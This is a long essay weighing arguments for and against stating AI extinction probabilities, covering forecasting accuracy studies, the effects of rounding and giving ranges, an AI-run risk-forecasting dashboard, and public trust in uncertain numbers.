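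Khan's remark shows that the same number can reassure one person and alarm another. One anecdote cannot show how often this happens, or whether Khan would have been easier to understand if she had called the danger "real but not overwhelming". Narayanan and Kapoor also say that 15 percent is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. This puts their own limit for optimism at roughly 0.015 percent, so they too find it useful to express an attitude to extinction as a probability.

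They call the experts' figures "pseudo-precise", but their complaint is mainly about method. The 15 percent figure was already round, and changing it to "10 to 20 percent" would not have made Khan's optimism less puzzling. They want every forecast to come with its process and evidence. They praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its reasoning, and they tell policymakers to ignore surveys that report only averages. They say they do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and they largely accept the general defence of the practice. But because they think nobody can yet justify these forecasts, they give governments today the same advice as someone who rejects all such numbers.

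### The charge in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and Hubinger publicly agreed. Several writers responded with versions of the charge that such numbers are made up. Most of them focused more than Narayanan and Kapoor had on what giving a number suggests about the person who gives it.

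Gold (2026), a software engineer, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that stating a probability implies expertise and evidence. Gold thinks most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic assume it is an expert estimate. During the Covid-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could study populations and compare earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold adds that Hubinger left college in 2019 and that Coxon has spent three years training models, and doubts that either knows much about biology, infrastructure or government.

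The point about experience is the weaker half of the argument, since Hinton has worked on AI for decades and gives similar figures, but the point about evidence applies to everyone. Gold accepts that technical people can use such probabilities among themselves to compare and update their beliefs, but wants no numbers in public warnings. This is the radical complaint, limited to public speech. It depends on how listeners interpret a number, and Gold offers only an impression of that, without data.

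*The contagion of fear* (Cantrill, 2026) focuses more on the alarm than on the number. Bryan Cantrill, who builds computers, recalls a prank from his first year at university, when he and some friends told a room full of students that a virus was spreading through their machines. People pulled out cables and lost their work, and some still believed in the virus after the pranksters confessed. Cantrill learned that because the public has to trust experts, experts must be especially careful when raising an alarm. Fear spreads faster than the evidence that might correct it, and after a while the number of frightened experts starts to look like evidence.

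The comparison is unfair to Hubinger in one respect, because Cantrill knew there was no virus, whereas Hubinger wrote that he earnestly believes in the danger. Cantrill's main demand, which does not depend on the prank, is for evidence. He quotes Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and complains that Coxon mentions attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons without explaining how they would kill everyone. He also argues that an AI can act on the physical world only through machines that people build and control. These objections are about method, and Cantrill would have them even if Coxon had said "quite likely". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes a related complaint. He defines risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and objects that "AI" is too vague to count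 as a hazard. He also asks what could be "similarly bad" to extinction.

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Amanda Shendruk (2026), who writes a newsletter about data, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that people believe the number because the speaker's reputation takes the place of the missing data. The public has to trust the source because it has no method to check. In Shendruk's view, an agreed method would not help because there would be nothing to put into it, and averaging many experts only turns many baseless numbers into one. On the tournament's resolved questions, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but those questions had answers that someone could check.

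Shendruk's own article shows how easily a forecast changes as people repeat it. It quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030. The probability stays above 10 percent while the period shrinks from ten years to about four, which makes the forecast much more alarming than Hubinger's.

Shendruk also argues that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, and cites a public database of more than 1,600 incidents, including fraud with faked videos and a child struck by a self-driving car. The incidents are real, but their rising number does not show that people would pay more attention to them if nobody mentioned extinction.

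In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist and columnist Tim Harford develops this worry differently, by asking what a forecast is for. People make predictions for small talk, for attention and to build a reputation, as well as to help with decisions. Tetlock made forecasts more useful by insisting on a clear definition and a deadline, but waiting to see who was right is no use if the forecast is that everyone will die. Harford sees more promise in forecasting smaller disasters, which people can observe and which may reveal something about the larger ones.

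Harford doubts that even an accurate number would help much. A maker of mainframe computers once forecast the world's demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. The forecast might have been right, but the company had not asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government could not learn from a correct p(doom) how AI might kill people or which rules would prevent it. Harford's objection comes close to the radical complaint, but his reason is practical, and he does not object to forecasts of events that can guide a decision.

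Harford leaves open whether exchanging such numbers crowds out better questions, which is an empirical matter. The expert panel's 2026 survey shows that one group can do both. Besides the deaths of a tenth of humanity, it included questions about how much money cybercrime would cost, whether large democracies would become authoritarian, and when a major government would stop the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The experts gave that last event an even chance of happening by 2030.

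## The case for stating a number

In 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked the US Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate the Bay of Pigs plan, in which Cuban exiles would land in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. Among themselves, the chiefs put the chance of success at about 30 percent. In their written report, they said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, later said they had expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable and approved the invasion, which failed. In 1977, Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures.

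*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the story to show how words can hide a disagreement. Nobody knows whether hearing "30 percent" would have changed Kennedy's mind, but he would at least have known that his advisers expected the plan to fail.

People who defend extinction probabilities think that phrases such as "a real risk" can mislead readers too. Two people can agree that extinction by AI is "unlikely" when one means 1 in 1,000 and the other means 1 in 4. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are critics of these probabilities, write of policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", but a reader can't tell whether 0.1 percent counts as negligible.

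Intelligence agencies have tried to solve the problem by giving words fixed meanings. On the scale used by the US Director of National Intelligence, "even chance" means 45 to 55 percent and "remote" means 1 to 5 percent. Analysts don't always use it. Friedman and colleagues point out that the 2017 intelligence report on Russian interference in the US election printed the scale, but none of its terms appeared in the key judgments. The agencies used "high confidence" and "moderate confidence" instead, which in principle describe how good the evidence is, not how likely the conclusion is to be true.

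Many analysts avoid numbers on purpose. The National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Defenders of numbers reply that the purpose of giving the higher number is to express greater conviction.

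### A belief, not a measurement

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest version of this reply in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He imagines experts who study whether people can reach Mars by 2050 and conclude that it is "very unlikely". The same phrase would apply to reaching Pluto by then, or the Andromeda galaxy, which would require new physics. The experts could invent more and more phrases to separate these cases, or they could put the chance of reaching Mars at "about 5 percent". "Unlikely" covers both 5 percent and 25 percent, but a space agency might plan differently for each.

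Alexander answers the charge of false precision by asking for the probability of heads in three cases. The first is a coin known to be fair, the second is a coin biased in an unknown direction, and the third is an unnamed process whose outcomes a stranger has sorted into "heads" and "tails". The answer is 50 percent each time, although the speaker knows a lot about the first case and nothing about the third. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind it should ask. Verbal answers also leave out how much evidence the speaker has. A philosopher who has spent a lifetime on religion and a teenager who has thought about it for two seconds can both say "I'm not sure" when asked whether God exists, without misleading anyone.

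This is a good answer to people who think that every probability is presented as a measurement. But the information missing from the number can matter a lot. Suppose each of the first two coins lands heads ten times in a row. The chance of another head is still 50 percent for the coin known to be fair. For the other coin, if every degree of bias was equally likely at the start, the chance rises to 11 in 12, or about 92 percent. Similarly, a speaker who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent might keep that figure for years or change it to 1 or 40 percent after next month's news. Someone who reads the number in a headline can't ask the speaker which it is, as a friend could.

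Alexander also argues that some subjective probabilities are demonstrably better than others. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, might give a 17 percent chance that a president will be impeached. Events the team gives a 17 percent chance happen about 17 percent of the time. Other good forecasters independently arrive at similar numbers, the estimate moves in the right direction when news comes in, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better in the long run than one who guessed. Alexander writes that anyone who objects to calling this number a probability can call it a "shmrobability", as long as they treat it the same way.

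Nobody can check the calibration of extinction probabilities, and a trader could not profit from them over the long run. Good forecasters don't converge on them either. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster and the median AI expert differed by a factor of eight. At most, the estimates can respond sensibly to news. A commenter in the forum discussion *Stop talking about p(doom)* adds that people test forecasts of sports and markets by betting money on them, but those who think others underestimate doom don't expect to live to collect their winnings.

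Alexander accepts that probabilities about AI are more "lightly held" than those about politics, but thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. On this view, a person who knew nothing about the danger should say 50 percent. Most people find that absurd, which shows that they do know something, for instance that most technologies have not destroyed the world. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* attacks the use of 50 percent, which is the weakest step in the argument. Ignorance alone doesn't determine a number, since someone equally ignorant who divided the future into extinction, permanent loss of control and survival would give extinction one third. But the rest of the argument still holds, because nobody in this debate claims to know nothing.

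Some critics also complain that people quote probabilities instead of giving reasons. Alexander replies that a probability is the result of someone's reasoning. He compares saying that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent to saying that climatologists believe in global warming, since both direct the listener to arguments that experts have made elsewhere. Bengio has published his arguments, but this defense is weaker for someone who has published only a number. The comparison with climatology also suggests more agreement than exists among AI experts.

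### Numbers that people can compare

Molly Hickman wrote *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She was defending her own field, since she worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus and had earlier worked at the Forecasting Research Institute. Her argument relies more on what people can do with several estimates than on what a single estimate means.

In Hickman's main example, one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10 percent. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1 percent chance, raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80 percent chance, goes only from 10 to 10.2 percent. The size of each change shows how much the attack surprised that person, which saying "I'm more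 worried now" would not.

In this example, Hickman calls the first person's change tenfold when it is a thousandfold, and the person's three figures are inconsistent. If there is a 1 percent chance of an attack that would justify an estimate of one in a thousand, today's estimate should be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The person's stated estimate is one in a million, which is ten times lower. The second person's figures are consistent, provided that the estimate would fall to 9.2 percent if no attack came. These errors support Hickman's argument, because nobody could have found them if the two people had said "negligible" and "rather worried".

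Narayanan and Kapoor complain that rerunning the 2022 tournament might produce different numbers. Hickman thinks this is an advantage, because changes in an estimate show how people interpret new evidence. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, newspapers carried one article explaining that Moscow probably would not attack, another headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine", and President Biden's warning that an invasion was a "distinct possibility". Meanwhile, the combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34 percent in mid-December to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February.

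The series is easier to follow than the headlines, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because Hickman chose the case after the invasion had happened. If Russia had not invaded, the same rise in probability would have looked like panic. The December forecast has a Brier score of 0.44, which is worse than the 0.25 a coin flip would have earned (lower scores are better).

Hickman also hopes that shorter-term forecasts about AI will show whose judgement to trust on extinction risk, since someone who is repeatedly surprised by the pace of progress may not understand what drives it. The first results are discouraging, because when the institute scored its 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their extinction estimates. A more direct method is to look for events that would change people's minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues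 describe a later institute project, which Hickman helped to run, where concerned and sceptical groups searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates most. The groups could compare these questions only because they had stated their estimates as numbers.

Like the reader who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Hickman points out that critics of extinction probabilities rely on them too. Hickman asks how much restrictions on AI would increase the risk, if they would, and which range of estimates the recommended policies suit. Friedman and colleagues make the same point about foreign policy: nobody can support a risky decision without believing that success is likely enough to make the decision worthwhile. Someone who refuses to give a probability still acts on one that others can't examine.

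None of this requires much precision. Hickman writes that the details of how p(doom) estimates are distributed matter less than finding the events that would precede a catastrophe and deciding how much risk is too much. Liron Shapira, whose own estimate is roughly 50 percent, asks guests on his debate show Doom Debates for theirs. He grants that if nearly everyone's estimate lay between 10 and 90 percent, arguing over whether 30 or 70 was the better answer would be a waste of time. He keeps asking because more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. Some give figures such as 0.1 percent, and others dispute the question. He estimates that the answer may yield only about one bit of information, but thinks it is the most useful bit at the start of a discussion.

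A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If a third of guests fall outside the range, learning whether a particular guest is one of them provides 0.92 bits, so Shapira's estimate is about right. A whole-number percentage has 101 possible values and could provide up to 6.7 bits. On Shapira's account, most of the detail in an answer such as "37 percent" adds little to the discussion.

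Shapira cites a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball as an example of how stating a number can help. Their disagreement about regulation became much clearer to him when Tegmark gave a probability above 90 percent and Ball gave one below 0.1 percent. Shapira thinks their policies follow from their estimates. People who dislike regulation could also talk themselves into low numbers, but the audience would still learn where the two differ.

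### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

These arguments show that a rough number can be useful. Researchers can test whether finer numbers contain real information, at least for events whose outcomes are soon known. Friedman and colleagues did this with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 with funding from a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts came from 1,832 people and covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The agency chose the questions for their relevance to foreign policy without trying to make them suitable for statistical models, so most answers came from personal judgement.

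All the participants gave percentages. The project assigned some of them at random to work in teams and gave some an hour's training in probability. At the end of each year, it named the top 2 percent "superforecasters". Participants could choose how precise to be, and they gave multiples of ten for about half of their forecasts and other multiples of five for another quarter.

Friedman and colleagues first calculated the Brier score of the original forecasts. They then divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into bins and replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its bin, to imitate an analyst using a word instead of a number. With three bins, which correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, every forecast above 67 percent became 83.3 percent. Two bins correspond to phrases such as "we judge that", which suggest only that something is more likely than not. For seven bins, they tried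 both equal widths and the official US scale, which has narrower bins at the two ends. Finally, they calculated the scores again. If a group's average score on a question rose from 0.160 to 0.200, rounding had made it 25 percent worse.

Forecasts on the same question are closely related, so Friedman and colleagues treated the 380 questions, rather than the 888,328 forecasts, as their sample. The table shows how much worse the scores became, giving the mean over all questions and then the median.

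| Forecasters | 7 bins, official scale | 7 equal bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% / 0.6% | 0.5% / 0.2% | 5.9% / 3.6% | 15.0% / 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.8% / 0.9% | 3.3% / 2.4% | 17.8% / 11.0% | 48.6% / 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% / 1.7% | 40.4% / 10.2% | 236.1% / 54.7% | 562.0% / 141.7% |
| Everyone | 0.7% / 0.9% | 1.9% / 1.2% | 11.8% / 7.3% | 31.4% / 22.1% |

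Rounding forecasts into two or three bins discards a lot of information, even from the weakest group. With seven bins, most people lost very little, and only the superforecasters lost much. The medians are a better guide than the superforecasters' enormous averages, which are partly an effect of dividing by small numbers. For example, a forecaster who gives 2 percent to an event that does not happen scores 0.0004. Rounding to 7.1 percent, the middle of the lowest of seven equal bins, raises the score to 0.0051, which is almost thirteen times as high but still excellent.

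For each question, Friedman and colleagues then looked for the smallest number of bins at which the median loss from rounding was no longer statistically detectable. The average was 6.1 bins, each about 16 percentage points wide, and the number was above seven for 42 percent of the questions. They also calculated the number for individuals. The average superforecaster could use 11.3 bins, each about 9 points wide. In their regression, an otherwise average participant who was not a superforecaster could use a little under four, each more than 25 points wide.

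These figures are conservative because a small loss may go undetected, especially for someone who made few forecasts. Even so, they give limited support to Alexander's argument, based on other research, that the last digit adds information when a superforecaster says 23 percent. This is because 20 and 23 percent fall into the same bin when there are eleven equal bins.

Friedman and colleagues found that training and teamwork increased the number of bins a person could use. After allowing for accuracy, they found no detectable effect of education, numerical skill or style of thinking. They conclude that intelligence agencies could get more information from their analysts by asking for numbers, without having to hire mathematicians.

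The results for low probabilities matter most for extinction, because the medians from the 2022 tournament and from the survey of AI researchers all lie between 0 and 14 percent, the lowest of the seven bins. When Friedman and colleagues rounded only the forecasts in this range, the superforecasters' median loss was 32.2 percent. For participants as a whole, the median score improved by 0.5 percent, or by 7.5 percent under the log score. Rounding helped because many people had been too confident. Almost a fifth of all forecasts were exactly 0 or 100 percent, and moving such a forecast towards the middle reduces the penalty when it is wrong. Fine distinctions among small probabilities therefore improved accuracy when they came from people with a proven record, but slightly reduced it in the typical case across all participants.

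The study probably understates the harm of using words instead of numbers, because it assumes that the listener takes each word to mean the middle of its bin. Listeners don't always do this. Kennedy, for example, took "a fair chance" to mean something quite different from what Gray intended. However, every participant began with a number, so the study cannot show whether people forecast better when they think in percentages than when they think in words.

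### What rounding costs

The loss from rounding a single estimate is easy to calculate. Suppose a speaker believes that an event has probability p but reports q. If the belief is right, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from luck, and no forecaster can avoid it. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for reporting q instead of p. For someone who believes 16 percent and says 20, the penalty is 0.04², or 0.0016. Luck contributes 0.1344, so rounding makes the expected score about 1 percent worse. The log score penalty for this change is also small, but the two rules differ about numbers close to zero.

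| Belief | Reported as | Extra Brier loss | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 17% | 0.000009 | 0.00003 |
| 16% | 20% | 0.0016 | 0.0053 |
| 3% | 5% | 0.0004 | 0.0049 |
| 0.38% | 1% | 0.00004 | 0.0025 |
| 0.38% | 0% | 0.00001 | infinite |

Rounding the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent to zero adds almost no penalty under the Brier score, and less than rounding it up to 1 percent would. Under the log score, however, a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. Friedman and colleagues had to change every forecast of zero to 1 percent before they could use the log score.

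Neither rule measures what a decision-maker would lose. In expected deaths among eight billion people, changing 16 percent to 20 makes a difference of 320 million, while changing 0.38 percent to 0 makes a difference of 30 million. But a government that would take precautions at 16 percent would almost certainly take them at 20 as well, whereas a probability of zero implies that no precaution is worth taking. The case for precision is therefore strongest for very small probabilities, where forecasters also have the least evidence. For the figures that usually appear in headlines, the arithmetic provides no reason to prefer 16.7 percent to 17, and little reason to prefer 16 to 20.

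### From eleven weeks to a century

The average forecast in the tournament came 76 days before its question closed. Friedman and colleagues checked whether easy, last-minute forecasts explained their results and found much the same pattern at shorter and longer horizons. They also say that their data cannot show how much precision helps in forecasts several years ahead, and extinction forecasts often run to 2100.

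Another difference, besides the length of time, is that the project had answers to hundreds of questions and could use them to identify superforecasters. Fine distinctions between probabilities were useful mostly in the superforecasters' predictions. No questions about extinction have been resolved, so nobody can tell whether a person who says 3 percent rather than 6 resembles the superforecasters or the participants whose small probabilities were more accurate when rounded. Skill in one field also may not carry over to another. Todd found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, do not have the best record on AI progress.

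Friedman and colleagues suggest that their result should extend to other fields, because foreign policy is unusually hard to forecast. Doctors, lawyers and climate scientists have better models and a larger number of similar cases to count, so if precision helps diplomats, it should help them too. This reasoning is sound for subjects that are easier to forecast than foreign policy, but extinction by AI is harder. Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even the strangest geopolitical events are far less unusual than AI extinction.

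Hickman argues that a lack of similar cases is no reason to give up, and cites an example from James Acton, who studies nuclear policy. Acton compares forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today to predicting a modern US presidential election using only the elections held before 1804. He still recommends trying, because the attempt raises useful questions, such as how much the danger would grow if Ukraine tried to retake Crimea. His argument supports making an estimate but gives a listener no reason to trust the resulting number.

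### Forecasting smaller losses

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a public dashboard on which AI models forecast a series of harms, many much smaller than extinction. It is an attempt to narrow the gap between forecasts that can be checked against outcomes and forecasts of extinction, which cannot. According to Harford, the series begins with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. The largest event is the death of at least 10 percent of humanity, so the series does not include extinction itself.

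At its launch in September 2026, the dashboard used four leading models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each one searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The institute publishes the median of the four and repeats the exercise every week. Because models don't tire, the institute can ask them about many more combinations of harm and deadline than it could ask people about.

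| Death of at least 10% of humanity | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| From any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The forecasts in this table are less exact than they look. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra), a fivefold difference. Harford reported the 2050 figure as less than 5 percent, perhaps from another week's run. If so, a figure that might shape a reader's opinion changed by more than a percentage point within weeks.

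Forecasts of smaller harms can be checked, because people will find out whether the harms happened. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked people about a smaller harm caused by AI, so some of the human forecasts can be checked too.

Accurate forecasts of small losses would not show that catastrophic losses can be forecast as well. A tenth of humanity is about 800,000 times as many people as a thousand, and extending a pattern that far raises the same difficulty as titotal's curve of terrorist attacks. Small and catastrophic losses may also have different causes. AIRO counts a harm if it reaches a threshold in deaths or in equivalent illness or economic damage, and sets 100,000 deaths equal to $220 billion. A wave of online fraud could pass that threshold without killing anyone, and would be little evidence about whether people can lose control of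 an AI system. The dashboard does separate cyberattacks and epidemics from incidents caused by misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, and its forecasts of those incidents are the closest to what people who fear extinction have in mind.

Weekly forecasts also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Fifty-two forecasts of whether a certain loss will occur by 2030 all depend on one outcome, so Friedman and colleagues counted questions, not forecasts. A good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to AIRO's questions. The Forecasting Research Institute justifies its use of AI models partly by noting that one of them matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. In November, Alexander called it an open question how far that success extends to less ordinary forecasts. About a year earlier, the institute had found that models did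 significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens.

Part of one of AIRO's conditional questions will soon have an answer. In September the models forecast that the best AI system would score 176 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, on 10 March 2027. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would turn 0.47 percent into about 0.67. If the real score is that high, the models should raise their estimates to be consistent. People will then be able to check the forecast of AI ability and whether the models raised their estimates, but not whether 0.67 percent is more accurate than 0.47.

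## Rounding, giving a range, or leaving the number out

Speakers who see some merit in both sides of this argument can compromise by rounding the number, giving a range or a minimum, adding a disclaimer, or describing the danger without a number. Each option addresses some of the three complaints (that the number has too many digits, that it is given at all, and that no one explains where it came from), but each also has a drawback.

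### Rounding to ten points or to one figure

Rounding addresses only the complaint that an estimate has too many digits. How much information is lost depends on the method. A speaker can round to the nearest ten percentage points, or to one significant figure, which is the first digit that isn't zero.

| Estimate | Nearest ten points | One significant figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median, 2022 tournament) | 0% | 0.4% |
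| 3% (AI experts' median, same tournament) | 0% | 3% |
| 16% (approximate mean of the AI researchers' survey) | 20% | 20% |

Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points turns both superforecasters' and AI experts' median estimates into 0%. The two groups then appear to agree that AI can't cause extinction, although the experts' median was eight times as high. Rounding to one significant figure preserves the difference because the rounding error is never more than a third of the original number.

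Rounding to one significant figure can also mislead. Two versions of the extinction question in the researchers' survey had means of 14.4 and 16.2 percent. These round to 10 and 20, so a gap of less than two points becomes a factor of two. For mid-sized probabilities, rounding to the nearest five points works better and turns both into 15. Close to 100 percent, a speaker should round the chance of survival instead. Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent becomes 100 to one significant figure, but the equivalent 0.01 percent chance of survival already has only one significant figure and stays the same.

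Rounding too early also causes errors. If Carlsmith had rounded his six factors to the nearest ten points before multiplying them, three would have gone up and none down, and the product would have been 6.3 percent instead of 5.1.

Rounding large numbers can help people remember them. Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, gave 1,047 American adults three short news excerpts containing six numbers in total. Some people saw exact figures, such as 41,282 applicants to the University of California, and others saw them rounded to one digit, such as 40,000. Everyone then had to recall the numbers. In the group that saw round numbers, 68 percent of answers came within 10 percent of the exact figure, compared with 49 percent in the group that saw exact numbers. The gap was wider when people had to calculate something from the numbers, such as the share of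 applicants who received an offer. On those questions, 60 percent of the round group's answers were that close, compared with 27 percent of the exact group's.

Nguyen and colleagues used numbers of four to six digits, and few people need help to remember "16 percent". They also adjusted the figures so that rounding never changed one by more than 10 percent. Rounding 16 to 20 changes it by 25 percent, so someone who remembered the 20 perfectly would have failed their test. If the result applies to probabilities at all, it supports rounding 16.7 to 17, but not 16 to 20. The scoring rules support much the same conclusion.

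A listener often can't tell that a speaker has rounded. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, by Kucharski, describes a quiz about phrases such as "realistic possibility". More than half of the percentages people gave were multiples of ten, and one person in five rounded every answer. "10 percent" may therefore be a deliberate approximation, a habit or an exact belief. Adding "about" doesn't seem to help much. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), readers thought official statistics with "estimated" or "around" in front of them were no more uncertain than the bare numbers.

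### What a range of probabilities can mean

A range answers the complaint about digits better than rounding does, because it states the uncertainty instead of leaving listeners to infer it from the last digit. But it has to be narrow enough to be useful. The review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes a trade-off, studied by Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster, in which widening a range makes it more likely to be right but less informative. A dinner guest who promises to arrive between noon and midnight will almost certainly keep the promise, but the host won't know when to start cooking.

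A host can judge a guest's predicted arrival time once the guest arrives, but nobody will ever be able to check an extinction probability against the true one. A speaker who widens the range from 10–20 percent to 5–50 percent therefore runs no greater risk of embarrassment and gets no credit later for having been right. The trade-off between accuracy and informativeness discourages ranges that are too narrow or too wide in most forecasts, but only the listener's impatience discourages either in extinction probabilities.

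Some people's ranges for AI risk are much wider than others. Hinton's is 10 to 20 percent. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligent AI, quotes two wider ranges. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. In 2023 an interviewer told Jan Leike, then a leader of safety research at OpenAI, that he himself would guess more than 10 percent and less than 90, and Leike replied that he would probably give the same range.

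| Speaker | Range | Top divided by bottom | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10–20% | 2 | 15% |
| Amodei | 10–25% | 2.5 | 17.5% |
| Legg | 5–50% | 10 | 27.5% |
| Leike | 10–90% | 9 | 50% |

Whether a range is too wide depends on what the listener has to decide. Any of these four is narrow enough for a government that would restrict AI at a 1 percent risk, but none of them, including Hinton's, is narrow enough for a government whose threshold is 15 percent. Even Leike's range excludes some estimates, which a range of 0 to 100 percent would not. The medians of both groups in the 2022 tournament lie below it, and Yampolskiy's near-certainty lies above it.

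People who need a single number will make one out of the range. Teigen reports that they often treat every value in an interval as equally likely, which leads them to the midpoint. For Leike that is 50 percent, a figure he didn't give. For Legg, whose range is 5 to 50 percent, it is 27.5 percent, but someone who thinks in ratios would choose about 16 percent, which is roughly three times the low end and a third of the high end.

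The meaning of a range of probabilities is also unclear. If scientists predict that the sea will rise by between one and seven feet, the actual rise will fall inside or outside that range. But giving a single event a chance of "between 10 and 20 percent" could mean that the speaker can't choose between those values. In that case, if both ends seem equally plausible, the speaker should make today's decision as though the chance were 15 percent. The range matters more when the speaker is deciding whether to investigate further before acting.

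A speaker might instead mean that the estimate could easily change. Scott Alexander's coin examples lack this information, which someone could supply by saying "about 15 percent, but a year of news could take me to 5 or 40". A range can also describe disagreement, such as the spread among the four AI models behind the AIRO dashboard.

The two ends of a range may also depend on what people do. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to a single p(doom) because a high figure may mean the speaker thinks nobody can prevent the catastrophe, or that people could prevent it but won't. If listeners mistake the second belief for the first, they may give up on preventing an avoidable disaster. A speaker with the second belief could say "5 percent if governments agree to stop, 60 percent if they don't". That is much more useful than "5 to 60 percent", and it partly answers the complaint about method because it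 states an assumption that others can dispute.

Attaching a confidence level to a range may not make it clearer. In one study that Teigen reviews, software developers estimated how long tasks would take, giving ranges meant to be right 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time. The ranges were equally wide in all three cases. If professionals can't adjust their ranges for work they do every day, a "90 percent interval" around an extinction probability is unlikely to reflect 90 percent confidence.

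### Whether listeners trust a range

Scientists and officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, participants read about the number of unemployed people in Britain, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The later experiments varied the width of the range, the wording and the topic.

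The table gives the combined effects in standard deviations, a unit in which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

| Added to the estimate | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A statement in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range slightly lowered trust in the number, and its effect on trust in the source was too small to distinguish from zero. The verbal statement lowered both more. Van der Bles and colleagues then repeated the test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article on unemployment. Those who saw the rate as 3.9 percent with a range from 3.7 to 4.1 found it somewhat less certain, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found the same pattern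 for Covid-19 statistics among 10,519 people.

In the third experiment, participants trusted the number as much when the text reported a fall in unemployment of "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" as when it gave 116,000 alone. When the text gave only "between 17,000 and 215,000", trust in the number fell by more than a third of a standard deviation. Hinton and Amodei give ranges without a central figure. On this evidence, readers would probably trust "about 15 percent, perhaps 10 to 20" more than "10 to 20 percent".

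Average effects can also hide opposite reactions. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, studies of environmental health risks found that 25 to 49 percent of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

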